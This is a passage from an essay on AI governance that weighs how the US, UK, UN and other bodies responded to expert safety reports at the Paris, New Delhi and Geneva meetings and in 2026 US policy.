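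Interviews would give the Owls opinions but not the data behind them. To get the data, Chan and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting to governments and outside auditors, and perhaps inspectors who work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at power plants. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. However, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) noted early on that some analysts worried that the institutes, which act as outside evaluators, might be less impartial because of their close, though productive, relationship with industry. Legal rights of access would help, because an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism of its models.

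### Paris and New Delhi

Governments also have duties when they receive expert advice. Under the minimal default position, they may reject the advice but may not hide, distort or deny it.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025. The French hosts had turned the safety summit into an "AI Action Summit", with more emphasis on innovation. Araujo and colleagues described this change in October 2024, so the hosts were not responding to the report.

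In his speech there, US Vice President JD Vance said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead, because excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. The British government, which had commissioned the report, said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

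Neither government misdescribed the experts. Vance gave a political reason, and Weinel lets politicians decide which questions matter. But Vance changed the subject instead of openly overruling the report, which would have meant saying what was in it and why he would act differently.

Something similar happened at the India summit a year later, shortly after the second edition. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI can't lead to a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the alternative as "real AI sovereignty", in which allies adopt American technology.

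Many people share the worry about distant bureaucracies, and it is reasonable to put to voters, but Bengio and his contributors had not recommended global governance or any other policy. A government could accept every finding about cyberattacks and biological weapons and still want to deal with those threats nationally. Kratsios's remarks leave it unclear whether the US government accepted the findings.

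These cases show a gap in the minimal default position, which constrains only what politicians say about expert advice. A politician who never mentions the advice can't break the rule, except perhaps by hiding the advice, which is impossible when the report is free to download. Weinel was writing about politicians like Mbeki, who constantly talked about science to justify his policy. Governments that receive advice on AI have found it easier to talk about other subjects. Written replies from governments, like those suggested earlier for the UN panel's findings, would close most of the gap if they were compulsory.

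### The Geneva dialogue

The UN panel was supposed to avoid this problem because it reports to the Global Dialogue. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Dialogue is meant to turn the panel's evidence into direction for policymakers.

More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the first Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. It lists the recurring themes as narrowing the gaps between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The list does not include Bengio's and Ressa's main warning, that nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems, though the meeting did have a session on safe and trustworthy AI.

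This emphasis reflects what governments wanted before they arrived. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Delegates from countries with little computing power have good reasons for their order, and the panel's report covers the concentration of AI in two countries as well as the loss of control. These delegates accepted the part of the advice that matched their concerns, which is legitimate as long as they don't claim that the panel ranked the concerns that way.

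In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) thinks the panel made this easier. In his view, its members assume that AI should spread quickly to poorer countries, although this would make those countries more dependent on the few companies whose power the panel describes. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity is political, even though the panel's mandate is "non-political". He is right about the assumption, but his criticism of it relies on the panel's own figures on concentration.

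UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the strongest use of the report. dpa-AFX quotes him as saying "The science is here" and "We can no longer say we did not know". He told governments "do not wait". As a politician, he is entitled to want shared rules. But the panel had also listed what scientists don't yet know, so he overstated its advice to hurry governments. This is a much smaller fault than Mbeki's, since the panel did find that AI is developing faster than the means to govern it. The minimal default position applies to politicians whether or not they want action.

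Soon after the Dialogue, the UN launched a commission on using AI for good. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Its task is practical, mainly to expand access and build trust. It is still odd that the UN gave seats to such companies but not to the independent scientists who had reported, a week earlier, how much power a few companies hold.

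### Washington after the Hugging Face break-in

The US government has been more active at home than its speeches abroad suggest. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 officials suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls. They then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, after deciding that its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. They clearly took technical evidence about these models seriously, but they acted with few rules and little transparency, so the public can't tell what the government's experts advised or whether they agreed. There may be good security reasons for keeping test results secret, but saying whether the experts agreed would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

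In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal controls and an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, and it looks like the government's main answer to the summer's warnings. On the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and President Xi Jinping had also just agreed to set up a US-China channel on AI safety, according to CBS News.

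The employees who signed the July letter had asked for tools to pace AI development across companies and countries. The accord provides outside auditors, which any such tool would need, but no way to pace development. The channel with China could start the international effort they wanted, or could remain a way to report accidents. Trump's refusal to slow AI down is a preference about speed and risk, which voters can judge for themselves, and he could express it without denying any expert finding. Voters could not learn from the accord whether their government thinks the experts are wrong about the danger, or right but that the benefits are worth it.
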